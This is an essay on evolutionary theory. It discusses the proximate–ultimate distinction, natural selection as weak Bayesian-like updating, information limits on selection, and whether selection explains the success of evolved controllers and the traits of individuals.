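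Facts about selection can still inform practical decisions. If people have inherited a strong taste for sugar, keeping sweets out of the house may work better than relying on willpower. But the decision to eat less sugar depends on wanting to be healthy or live longer. *Read the Sequences* leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to each person's moral philosophy, and its author would happily redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. He has no obligation to keep his taste for sugar just because it contributed to his ancestors' fitness.

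Some philosophers draw a sceptical conclusion from evolution. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if selection strongly influenced human values, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to match moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Even if her argument succeeds, it doesn't support replacing those values with fitness.

### Are the two kinds of explanation really separate?

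Correcting these errors requires separating the history of selection on a trait from the way the trait works in an individual, which corresponds to Mayr's division between ultimate and proximate causes. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, argue that the two are often entangled. The division suits Mayr's example of a migrating warbler because winter comes whether or not the bird migrates, but in many other cases, what organisms do changes the selection on them.

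Peahens prefer males with certain tails, so these males have more offspring. The preference is a proximate cause of mating, since it works in the peahen's brain and develops partly through experience. It also causes selection on the tail, so it is part of the ultimate explanation too. As tails change, so does selection on the preference. Similarly, earthworms alter the structure and chemistry of the soil, and their descendants' water-balance organs then evolve in that altered soil. Biologists call this niche construction.

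How organisms develop can also affect which variants arise. In lakes that formed after the last ice age, several populations of sticklebacks have separately lost much of their pelvis. Laland and colleagues suggest that features of pelvic development may have made this change easier. Selection would then explain why the reduced pelvis spread, and development would help explain why it kept appearing.

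They keep the distinction between asking how a trait works and asking why it exists, and they accept Mayr's view that the answers complement each other. But they reject the further claim that proximate processes never belong in an ultimate explanation, which many biologists think follows from Mayr's view.

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) had defended the distinction almost a year earlier in *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences*, which Laland and colleagues cite as an example of the view they oppose. Scott-Phillips and his co-authors worried that researchers on human behaviour were presenting one kind of explanation as the other. Kurzban (2011), in *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?*, relays their example that babies cry to signal their needs. This is an ultimate explanation, and a proximate one, such as that cold or hunger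 sets off the crying, would not compete with it.

Cognition and Culture's *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences* reports the criticism that advocates of strong reciprocity confuse ultimate and proximate explanations. Strong reciprocity is the readiness to cooperate and to punish cheats even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. The issue can be seen in the helping game, where a non-helper who meets a helper has five offspring and a helper who meets a helper has four. If helpers punish non-helpers, the non-helper loses two offspring and the punisher loses half an offspring. A non-helper among punishing helpers then has three offspring, fewer than a helper has, so selection favours helping.

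Punishment is a proximate mechanism here, but it changes the direction of selection, as Laland and colleagues would emphasise. Scott-Phillips and colleagues are also right that something remains unexplained. As long as non-helpers exist, helpers who punish them have half an offspring fewer per meeting than helpers who don't. An ultimate explanation of cooperation through punishment must therefore also explain why punishers persist.

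Dickins and Barton (2012), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, replied that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they attack, and that standard theory already covered their examples. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, reaffirmed that the distinction has explanatory value but maintained that it had encouraged a harmful belief that development is irrelevant to evolution.

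Dickins and Barton are right about much of the feedback. Models in which fitness depends on what others do, such as the helping game, have long included behaviour as a source of selection, and R. A. Fisher described how a mating preference and a showy trait could drive each other's evolution decades before Mayr's article. Their reply is less convincing about development. The replicator equation describes how existing types change in frequency, but not how those types arise. Standard theory can allow for some types arising more often than others, but biologists have to study development to find out which ones do. How often this bias changes the course of evolution is an empirical question.

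Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends abandoning the term "ultimate cause" because it mixes two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between a trait's mechanism and its adaptive function. Separating them removes much of the puzzle about peahens, because a mechanism can also be part of another trait's history. The preferences of earlier peahens were mechanisms in their brains, and they are also historical causes of the tails that peacocks have now.

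Culture is a harder case because genetic selection is not the only process that can give a trait its design. Laland and colleagues point out that people gradually improved projectile points and electric motors by copying and modifying earlier designs, and that these improvements did not depend on differences in inclusive fitness. That history explains a motor's design better than the evolution of the human brain does, so treating all culture as a proximate mechanism leaves out part of the explanation. But a cultural process is still distinct from the individuals who take part in it. Laland and colleagues cite a study which concluded that cultural evolution is the main influence on word order in languages, and the speakers need not have intended the changes.

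The challenge therefore changes what belongs in an account of a trait's history, but the five errors are still errors. A peahen's choice of mate can affect selection on the next generation's tails, but she need not want descendants. If the showiest males began to father sickly chicks, that alone would not change her preference.

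## Natural selection as weak updating on evidence

If the showiest peacocks began to father sickly chicks, peahens with other preferences would have more surviving chicks. If the preferences were heritable, most peahens in the population would eventually prefer other males, even though no individual peahen had taken the chicks' poor health into account.

Natural selection resembles learning, and the mathematics supports the comparison up to a point. The replicator equation gives a type's next frequency from its present frequency and fitness. It has the same form as Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence.

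### Coins and controllers

Someone who follows Bayes's rule starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. They multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and divide by the overall probability of the evidence so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently matched the two rules term by term.

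| Bayes's rule | Replicator equation |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Present frequency of a type |
| Likelihood | Fitness |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean fitness |
| Probability after the evidence | Frequency in the next generation |

Suppose a bag contains 100 coins. Ninety are fair, nine land heads 90% of the time, and one has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The overall probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.541, so the probability that the coin is fair falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.541, or 83%.

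Suppose the animals in a population inherit the gain of a temperature controller. In 90% of the animals the gain has the wrong sign, so the controller makes every error worse. In 9% it has the right sign but is too weak, and in 1% it is adequate. The fitnesses of these groups are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, respectively. The calculation is the same as for the coins, with each generation replacing a toss that lands heads.

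| Generations (or heads in a row) | Wrong sign (fair coin) | Weak (90% heads) | Adequate (two heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 52% | 48% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 4% | 96% |

The weak gain spreads at first because most of its competitors have the wrong sign. It peaks at about 75% of the population in the ninth generation, then declines as the adequate gain replaces it. The adequate gain passes half the population in the 21st generation. No individual learns anything during this time. An animal born with the wrong sign in the tenth generation keeps it for life, as its ancestors did, but there are fewer such animals.

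### Where the likeness fails

Shalizi claims that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, which is a weaker claim than that replicating populations reason. He describes updating as an especially simple case of the equation, equivalent to selection without new variation in a fluctuating environment. If someone has two savings accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total also changes by the replicator equation, but nobody would conclude that the accounts are learning about interest rates.

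Shalizi's main theorems describe updating when every available hypothesis is false. Under his conditions, the probability moves towards the hypotheses that diverge least from the real process. In his example, a process produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in blocks of even length, so a single one between two zeros never occurs. Every available hypothesis gives that sequence some chance, so the updater never rules it out, but the combined predictions still become as good as possible. Similarly, selection can favour only the best of the existing types, but a type can do well without matching its surroundings exactly.

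Another difference is that fitness can depend on how common each type is, whereas the likelihood of heads does not depend on how many people think the coin is fair. In the helping game, for example, every animal's fitness falls as helpers become rarer.

Harper extends the comparison to such cases by measuring how far a population is from a stable mixture of types. He uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives, in bits, how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. He proves that in the continuous-time version of the equation, this divergence shrinks as a population near the stable mixture approaches it. The divergence also shrinks in the sickle-cell population, whose stable mixture has the ordinary allele at 89%. If the two alleles start out equally common, the divergence falls from 0.50 bits to 0.28 in one generation.

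In Harper's version, the stable mixture of alleles takes the place of the truth. But that mixture is stable because of how the alleles affect each other's carriers, whereas a coin is fair or biased regardless of anyone's opinion. The population partly creates the balance it approaches, so this is inference only in a loose sense.

Mutation requires a different kind of updating. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that selection followed by mutation has the form of prediction in a hidden Markov model, where the unknown can change between observations. In the coin example, someone might secretly swap the coin between tosses, so a careful observer would update on each result and then allow for a possible swap.

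Suppose that only the adequate and weak gains remain, and that 1% of the offspring of adequate parents get the weak gain through a copying error. The adequate gain then settles at 90% of the population. An observer who suspected swaps would also stop short of certainty, and would be right to do so if swaps happened. But the mutation rate depends on how accurately cells copy DNA, and it need not match how often the environment changes.

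Akyıldız concludes that evolution works more like a tracking algorithm than a learning one. In many models of this kind, the effect of old observations fades exponentially, so only recent conditions matter much.

Natural selection also differs from Bayesian updating because it involves chance. Two people who apply Bayes's rule to the same prior and the same tosses must reach the same answer, but two small populations in identical surroundings can evolve differently. If the population in the example always has 100 animals, only one of them starts with the adequate gain. That animal has 1/0.541, or 1.85, offspring on average, but if parents are drawn at random in proportion to fitness, there is a 15% chance that it leaves none. The adequate gain would then be lost after one generation, whereas Bayes's rule would not eliminate the best hypothesis by chance.

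### Fitness as a prediction

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, take the comparison further and propose to define fitness as a likelihood. If s is a type and e is a state of the environment, they write

w_s(e) = α(e) · p(e|s)

Here p(e|s) is the probability that type s in effect assigns to state e, and α(e) is a factor that is the same for every type. So the fittest type is the one whose traits best predict the environment.

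Their simplest example has two types and two states. To make it concrete, suppose that one kind of plant doubles in number in wet years and halves in dry ones, and another kind does the reverse. With α = 2.5, the first kind in effect assigns a probability of 2/2.5, or 80%, to a wet year, and the second kind assigns 20%. A type's average growth rate is

ln α − H − D

where H measures how unpredictable the weather is, and D is the divergence between the weather's real probabilities and the ones the type assigns. If 70% of years are wet, D is 0.028 for the first kind and 0.583 for the second (using natural logarithms). The first grows by 32% a year on average and the second shrinks by 24%.

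A third kind could do better than either. If five in six of its offspring were suited to wet years and the sixth to dry ones, it would multiply by 1.75 in wet years and 0.75 in dry ones. That amounts to assigning a wet year a probability of 70%, the true probability, so D would be zero and its numbers would grow by 36% a year. The formula shows how much a type loses by being badly matched to the weather.

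Bettencourt and colleagues also conclude that the population comes to mirror the environment, so 70% of the plants would be of the wet-year kind. They let the population settle separately for each state of the environment and then average over the states. That would suit organisms that can change type when the weather changes. If the plants inherit their type, the wet-year kind takes over instead of settling at 70%. If the two kinds start out equally common, the wet-year kind outnumbers the other by 65,536 to 1 after 20 years, 14 of them wet.

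Treating every fitness as a likelihood also raises a problem. A type's probabilities for all the possible states must add up to 1, so one type can't assign a higher probability than another to every state. But one type can be fitter than another in every state. In the helping game, a non-helper has one more offspring than a helper whichever partner it meets. The prisoner's dilemma, which Bettencourt and colleagues analyse, has the same structure. Adding an outcome that never happens, like tails in the coin example, can make such cases fit, but then the "prediction" is partly about something fictitious.

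They present the redefinition as a solution to the circularity in "survival of the fittest". Defining fitness as expected reproductive success already avoids the circularity, but the new definition also connects growth to information about the environment. They say the match with Bayes's rule is exact only for pure selection among asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, and that mutation, drift and recombination modify it.

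### Mutations as experiments

Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the Bayesian analogy breaks down at mutation, which he compares to an experiment instead. When an asexual parent has a mutant offspring, the two share an environment and nearly all their genes. He treats the parent as the untreated control and the offspring as the treated subject. The difference between their fitnesses is then the causal effect of the mutation. Point mutations, which change a single letter of DNA, occur more or less regardless of whether they will help, so they resemble treatments assigned at random.

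Iacovacci divides the change in mean fitness over a generation into two parts:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄

The first part is the effect of selection, as in Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the second part, τ is the average effect of mutation on the offspring of a given type, and E[wτ] is the average of τ over the population, with more weight on parents that reproduce more. In the population that settled at 90% adequate gains, the variance in fitness is 0.0009 and the mean is 0.99, so selection adds 0.0009 to mean fitness every generation. Copying errors subtract the same amount, so the population stays where it is.

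The equation is correct under his assumptions and shows what mutation contributes, but it is doubtful whether it describes *inference*. An experimenter compares treated and untreated groups and draws a conclusion about the treatment, whereas in evolution the parent and its mutant offspring reproduce at different rates and nothing draws a conclusion. A single pair is also very weak evidence, since either may die by accident. Iacovacci writes that selection retains mutations whose effects are not negative, but in a finite population most beneficial mutations disappear. His framework also covers only asexual organisms in a constant environment, and he notes that recombination and interactions between genes would test it.

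Iacovacci reads Akyıldız as having shown that selection with mutation cannot be a Bayesian update, but Akyıldız calls it a dynamic form of Bayesian updating. They agree about the equations and disagree about whether updating about a changing world still counts as Bayesian.

### How slowly a small advantage spreads

The differences between the three gains are large, so the adequate gain spreads quickly. Most advantages are probably much smaller. Suppose an allele raises fitness by 1% and starts at a frequency of 0.1%. Each generation multiplies its odds (its frequency divided by that of the alternative) by 1.01. To reach 99.9%, the odds must rise from 1:999 to 999:1, which takes about 1,390 generations. With human generations of 25 years, that is nearly 35,000 years.

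One generation of this selection provides evidence as strong as the testimony of a witness who tells the truth 50.25% of the time and lies otherwise. If 1,390 such witnesses testified independently, and the expected 50.25% of them told the truth, their combined testimony would change the odds only slightly. Selection over 1,390 generations has a larger effect because every generation shifts the odds in the same direction, as if all the witnesses agreed.

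A bit is the information one gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A rise from one in a thousand to nearly everyone is a 999-fold increase, or almost ten doublings, so the population gains about 10 bits. This is a rate of one bit every 139 generations.

This calculation assumes that the allele is already common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it. A new mutation starts as a single copy. If carriers average 1.01 offspring, with the usual random variation, the first carrier has a 36% chance of passing on no copies. J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s that a new beneficial allele's chance of eventually spreading is only about twice its advantage, or about 2% for an advantage of 1%. So about 98 of every 100 new copies of an allele like this one disappear, and it may have to arise dozens of times before it spreads.

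### What a bit costs

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a population gives up growth as it acquires information, because while the better type is still spreading, the population reproduces less than it would if everyone already belonged to that type. In the controller example, the share of the population with an adequate gain rises from 1% to 95.6% in 50 generations, which is 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 bits. Over the same period, a population that had only adequate gains from the start would have grown 95.6 times as large as this one, so this population loses one doubling of growth for each bit it acquires.

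Kimura's theory relied on restrictive assumptions, and results from later experiments with *Escherichia coli* violated it. The bacteria had mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Regret, a measure from computational learning theory, is more robust. It is how much worse a learner has done than the best single option in hindsight. For a population, regret is the shortfall in growth relative to the most successful lineage. Bounds based on regret account for the *E. coli* results.

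Regret has an upper limit because no type's frequency can exceed 100%. If a type starts at frequency x₀, and mutation and drift are negligible, the population can't fall more than log₂(1/x₀) doublings behind that type, however many generations pass. For the adequate gain, which starts at 1%, the limit is log₂ 100, or 6.6 doublings. The limit also holds when the environment fluctuates or fitness depends on frequency.

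Learning theorists call the same rule multiplicative weights and use it to combine the advice of many experts. In general, no other rule can consistently outperform it at choosing among a fixed set of options in an unpredictable environment. The rule uses evidence well, so "weak" refers to how little evidence each generation provides and how small the resulting change is.

### The one-bit limit

The number of offspring limits how many bits a species can gain per generation. Suppose each pair of parents has four offspring, and only two survive to breed. Even if survival depended entirely on a single heritable trait, that trait's frequency could at most double. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he published in 1995. If a pair has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. That is one bit for four offspring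 and three bits for sixteen.

Worden counts only information that shows in the organism. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. If their weights used to vary by 10 kg around the average and now vary by 5 kg, it has gained another bit. The limit applies to all such traits combined, including immunity, body size and intelligence.

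In one of his examples, a new sense organ requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The right combination is far too unlikely to arise at once, so he divides the organ's evolution into ten stages of four bits, each with a 2% advantage. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, even without counting the wait for useful variants to appear.

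Worden applies the limit to the human brain. Animals have had roughly 100 million generations since the first complex eyes, so if a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its inherited design contains at most 10 million bits. The rapid expansion of the human brain took about two million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each it would be 80,000. At the same rate, those generations would have added 8,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the total. He concludes that language must rely mainly on older mechanisms. That is plausible, but a change that adds few bits can still be important. For example, a mutation that made some brain cells divide once more might contain very little information and still double their number.

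Yudkowsky popularised a similar limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that a mammalian population gains at most about one bit per generation, and that each harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, whether its effect is large or small. With one error per 100 million letters of DNA copied, selection of this strength could protect only about 100 million meaningful letters from these errors. Each letter carries two bits, so everything that specifies a human being would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

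Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, but it did not give the expected result. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and found that the amount of information a population could maintain increased with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, all three billion letters of the human genome could be meaningful. In an addendum, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure. He kept the estimate of roughly one bit per generation, arguing that species do not appear to gain thousands of bits at a time. This argument relies on observed rates of evolution, so it does not establish an upper limit.

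### What recombination changes

The simulation included sexual reproduction, in which offspring receive a new combination of their parents' genes. The physicist David MacKay had argued in 1999 that this recombination greatly increases the information a population can gain per generation. Worden, who disputes the result, describes MacKay's model. Each individual has G positions in its genome, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. In this model, the population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits with recombination.

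For example, if G is 10,000 and half the positions are good at the start, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and restores the variation, so the next generation can improve by about the same amount.

MacKay counts this as 40 bits, which is misleading. The share of good versions at each position has risen only from 50% to 50.4%, so a guess about whether a particular position is good would be hardly more accurate than before. By the usual measure of information, all 10,000 positions together have gained about half a bit. The gain accelerates, though, and if recombination keeps the positions independent, the tenth generation adds almost nine bits. Recombination can therefore exceed the one-bit limit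 in this model, because every position can change slightly at the same time.

Worden replies that the model is too unrealistic to matter. He argues that adding up good positions makes no sense for a protein, whose shape depends on its whole sequence, or for a chain of chemical reactions that stops when one enzyme fails, and that fitness is at the very least a product of many factors. The last point does little to support his case, because the fitter half survives in MacKay's model, so only the ranking matters, and multiplying positive factors gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Worden's objection is stronger for organs whose parts are useless unless they all fit together than for traits such as height, which many genes influence slightly.

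He also says he can think of no mechanism by which sex would help a useful variant take over a population. But recombination need not speed up any single variant. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete until one lineage has both. Recombination can bring them together, so they can spread at the same time. The ten stages of Worden's sense organ could overlap if each part were useful without the others.

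### Why weak selection is efficient

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a more general limit. They measure the information selection contributes as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with selection and without it. If selection makes little difference to where populations end up, it has contributed little information.

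In each generation, this information can grow by at most kN times the average of

C = Σ x · ŵ · log₂ ŵ

Here N is the population size, x is a type's frequency, and ŵ is its fitness divided by the mean. C measures how much fitness varies. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. If half the population has twice the mean fitness and the other half has zero fitness, C is one bit. The limit for 1,000 asexual individuals is then 1,000 bits per generation, far above the limits of Kimura and Worden.

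Strong selection falls far short of this limit. Suppose a new allele appears in one of 1,000 individuals, and only that individual reproduces, so the allele takes over at once. Without selection, its chance of taking over would have been one in 1,000, so the gain is 10 bits. But C is also 10 bits in that generation, which makes the limit 10,000 bits. The gain is so much smaller because most of the selection went into making the allele take over immediately, which does not affect the final outcome. Kimura and Worden ignored chance and in effect assumed selection of this kind, which is why their limits were so much stricter. When selection is weak, a population can gain up to N bits for each bit of C, instead of one.

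Selection can be efficient without being fast. For the allele with a 1% advantage, selection raises a new copy's chance of taking over a population of 1,000 from 0.1% to about 2%. Hledík and colleagues' formula gives an average gain of only 0.06 bits per new copy. The gain would reach 10 bits only if the copy were certain to take over.

Selection can have a large total effect even when it acts weakly on each gene. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining positions, each with a better and a worse version that differed in fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information in total, less than a tenth of a bit per position, which corresponds to having the better version about two-thirds of the time. The average individual had the better version at about 670 positions, whereas chance alone would give 500 with a standard deviation of 16.

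Their results also help to explain what went wrong with the 25 megabytes. If μ is the mutation rate, strong selection on a single position can maintain about 0.69/μ bits for each bit of C. Weak selection can maintain

N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ))

For an error rate of one in 100 million and a population of 10,000, the first figure is 69 million bits and the second is about a trillion. When Nμ is large, the second formula becomes 1/(4μ²), the same inverse square that Wei Dai found. Yudkowsky's rule of one death per mutation leaves out this possibility. But the trillion is a theoretical maximum for independent positions. When selection is strong overall, neighbouring genes interfere and the population maintains less information.

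### Counting selected sites

One way to try to avoid these models is to count the letters of DNA that selection protects. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts from the premise that changes to at least 7% of the human genome typically reduce fitness. That is about 210 million letters, twice as many as Yudkowsky's withdrawn bound allowed. At two bits each, they would amount to roughly 50 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

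Peck and Waxman argue that such a count can greatly overstate the information that selection has created. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves until no single change would improve it. If genes do not interact, about three-quarters of the letters have to change first. If every letter affects the value of every other, the population gets stuck on a minor peak after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations, where L is the number of letters in the genome. For five million letters, that is about 17 mutations.

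After those 17 mutations, changing any letter would reduce fitness. Counting protected letters would therefore give 10 million bits, although selection has altered only one letter in about 300,000 and the rest of the sequence is still random. The other letters matter now because the 17 changes happened to suit them.

The example shows that selection can protect a sequence it did not shape. It does not show that the human figure is wrong by a similar factor, because real genes interact much less than in the example. Peck and Waxman instead propose measuring how much the theory of natural selection reduces one's uncertainty about an organism, given the fitness of every possible type. This is a better definition, but nobody knows those fitnesses for most organisms.

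### What selection cannot do

A reasoner can also think of a new hypothesis, whereas selection can only change the frequencies of variants that already exist. Suppose a controller that removed its lasting error would have a fitness of 1.05, but no animal in the population has one. Its frequency is zero, and multiplying that by 1.05 still gives zero. The controller cannot spread until a mutation or a new combination of genes produces it, and even then its first carrier may die young.

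An engineer who knows how a heating system works can calculate that a very high gain with a slow sensor will make the temperature swing out of control, and reject the design without building it. Natural selection removes such a gain from a population only when animals are born with it and leave fewer offspring. The result also applies only to the variant tested. In the replicator equation, the poor performance of a gain of 3 does not lower the frequency of a gain of 4, even if 4 is equally bad.

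The difference is greatest when conditions reverse. After 50 generations in the example, animals with the wrong-signed gain should make up about one in 13 trillion of the population, so in practice there are none. Suppose a change elsewhere in the body then reversed the effect of the controller's output, so that only the formerly wrong sign would work. An engineer would fix this by swapping two wires, but the population would have to wait for a mutation to bring back the variant it had lost.

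Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can learn in a richer sense than this. Past selection affects how organisms develop, which may make some useful kinds of variation more likely. A population that had often gone through such reversals might, for example, have evolved a gene in which a single mutation switches the sign. Akyıldız considers the related possibility that mutation itself adapts, and still regards the result as tracking. In both cases, selection still cannot favour a useful variant until some organism has been born with it.

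## Whether an evolved controller owes its success to selection

A mammal's nerves, blood vessels and muscles keep its temperature steady. Selection shaped this controller over many earlier generations. One can say that the controller succeeds because of its structure, or because selection gave it that structure. People disagree about whether the second explanation adds anything to the first.

The disagreement is relevant to a general view about knowledge, that reliable success in an uncertain world depends on using evidence. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, because it keeps a room warm without beliefs or inferences. Whether it is one depends on how much of its success is due to the process that produced it.

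### Two arguments about credit

The screening-off argument gives the process no credit:

1. A finished controller works only through its parts and their connections to its surroundings.
2. The process that produced it, whether an engineer's reasoning or natural selection, is not one of those parts.
3. Once we know the parts and connections, knowing where they came from adds nothing to our explanation of how the controller works.
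4. No part of a thermostat forms beliefs or draws inferences.

It concludes that thermostats and many evolved controllers succeed by "arational" means, which are neither rational nor irrational. The fact that inventors can be wrong about how their own inventions work supports the third premise. Lee de Forest, for example, who invented an early electronic amplifier in 1906, believed that it depended on the gas left in its glass tube, but other engineers later found that it worked better with the gas pumped out.

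The evidence argument starts from the match between a controller and its surroundings:

1. A controller works only if it matches its surroundings. For example, a heating controller needs a positive gain if more output makes the room warmer.
2. Most possible controllers don't match, so we need to explain why most of those we find do.
3. The explanation is a process that used evidence. An engineer knew that boilers heat rooms, or selection removed variants that worked badly.
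4. If something succeeds because of an earlier good use of evidence, its success is rational, even if it only carries out the result.

According to this argument, the controller's success is indirectly rational. The fourth premise is the doubtful one, and its defenders support it with ordinary cases. Someone who worked out the best route to the office last year may now drive it without thinking, and this still seems rational. She might then give the directions to a visitor who has no map, write general rules for finding the way, and finally build a machine that follows them. Her reasoning explains the success in each case, so it is hard to say where the success stops being rational.

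But if the road is closed, the driver can work out another route, while the machine goes on applying its rules. The machine is rational if that requires only that its rules came from good reasoning, but not if it includes the ability to reconsider. The driver is rational in both senses.

An evolved controller can be called indirectly rational only if one also grants that natural selection has a low degree of rationality. Selection doesn't reason, but it changes frequencies much as weak evidence changes probabilities.

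### What screening off establishes

A nearer cause screens off a more distant one when, given the nearer, the distant one adds nothing to the prediction of the effect. For a controller in given surroundings, this means

P(success | structure, history) = P(success | structure)

"Success" means the controlled variable stays close to its reference value. The controller's structure includes its sensor, gain and wiring, and its history is how it came to have them.

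Suppose that two animals from the population, one from the start and one from the fiftieth generation, both inherited temperature controllers with adequate gain. If their bodies and surroundings are otherwise the same, they control their temperature equally well, although only the second has 50 generations of this selection behind it.

If we pick an animal at random without examining its gain, the chance that the gain is adequate is 1% at the start and 96% after 50 generations, so history makes a great difference. This is consistent with the equation, which applies only once we know the structure. The equation helps explain why a particular controller works, given its structure, whereas the evidence argument is about why most of the controllers we find have a structure that works.

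Screening off also does not show that a distant cause deserves no credit. If a plumber repairs a pipe, whether it leaks tomorrow depends on the state of the pipe, and someone who has examined the pipe thoroughly learns nothing more about whether it will leak from hearing about the repair. The plumber still deserves credit for the dry floor.

The same reasoning would deny credit to deliberate planning. Once a chess player has moved, the strength of the move depends on the position, not on how she chose it, but her thinking still helped her find a strong move. So the screening-off argument shows that we should study the controller itself to learn how it works, but it doesn't show that the controller owes nothing to its origin.

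### Is the disagreement only about a word?

One response, which is mostly right, is that the two sides agree about what happens when an engineer designs a thermostat or a population evolves, and differ only over the word "rational". Both sides' claims are true when stated without that word: one side claims that nothing in a thermostat draws inferences, and the other claims that a process using evidence made working thermostats common.

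Philosophers have a similar choice with the word "justified". In 1979 Alvin Goldman distinguished two kinds of theory: those on which a belief's justification depends only on the person's present state of mind, and historical theories, on which it also depends on how the person came to hold the belief. On Goldman's own theory, which is historical, people who have forgotten where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can still be justified in believing it, because a reliable process produced the belief. Whether the belief is true depends only on which city is the capital. Similarly, whether a thermostat works depends on its structure and surroundings, but calling its success "indirectly rational" also describes its past.

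Even without the word, whether the controller is an adaptation for what it does is still a factual question. Taking the controller apart can't answer it without evidence about its ancestors or related species.

### Can selection explain an individual's traits?

Even if selection explains why working controllers are common, it may not explain why a particular animal has one. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that it doesn't. He compared selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why all the children in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of those children, can. To explain that, one would have to describe how Sam learned to read.

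Karen Neander objected that selection does more than filter existing variants. Suppose a complex trait needs two mutations, the second occurs in one birth in a million, and the population has a million births per generation. If 1% of newborns have the first mutation, a newborn will have both about once in 100 generations. If selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, this will happen about once per generation. Selection therefore helps to explain how complex traits arise, as well as how they spread.

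Sober could accept this and still deny that selection explains the traits of any particular individual. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, describes Sober's claim as being about why an individual has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones. In Neander's example, selection explains why there are animals with both mutations, but the example doesn't show that any one of these animals would have lacked them if selection had been different.

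*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) sets out Sober's argument using a small family tree. One asexual organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, which also have G. A rival has trait B and leaves none. If selection had favoured B instead, the first organism would have left either no offspring or the same offspring with the same traits. Neither outcome would have given those offspring B, so Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B. The argument assumes that an organism could not have had a different parent.

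Birch grants this assumption but rejects the test. Under the test, a cause helps explain why one thing happened rather than another only if reversing that cause would have produced the other. Suppose a traveller can't get from London to Paris because of leaves on the line and a drivers' strike. Removing just one obstacle would not get the traveller to Paris, but both help explain why the traveller is in London rather than Paris.

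Sober's test gives an even stranger result for moths. Suppose predators always kill pale moths before they breed, and a dark moth inherited its colour. If its parents had been pale, it would not have existed, so the test implies that its parents' alleles don't help to explain why it is dark rather than pale. They obviously do, so the test must be wrong.

Birch replaces it with one from Michael Strevens. We imagine the most plausible way the other outcome could have come about, then look for what would have had to be different. To explain why an insect resembles a stick rather than a leaf, for example, we imagine its ancestors gradually becoming leaf-like. The intermediate forms would probably have been poor copies of both, and predators would have eaten them. For the insect to resemble a leaf, selection would therefore have had to be different, so selection helps to explain why it resembles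 a stick.

For evolved controllers, the result of Strevens's test depends on which alternative we consider. If a single mutation can reverse the sign of the gain, an animal with the wrong sign would most plausibly have got it from a new mutation in the egg or sperm it came from. Past selection could have been the same, so by this test it doesn't explain why a particular animal has the right sign. But if we ask why a mammal generates its own heat rather than basking like a lizard, the alternative would require many changes over many generations, and past selection would almost certainly have had to be different.

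Birch thinks the new test works best for the fit between an organism and its environment, where an explanation is most needed. You could know exactly how a chameleon grows its long tongue and gripping claws and still be surprised at how well they suit it to catching insects in trees.

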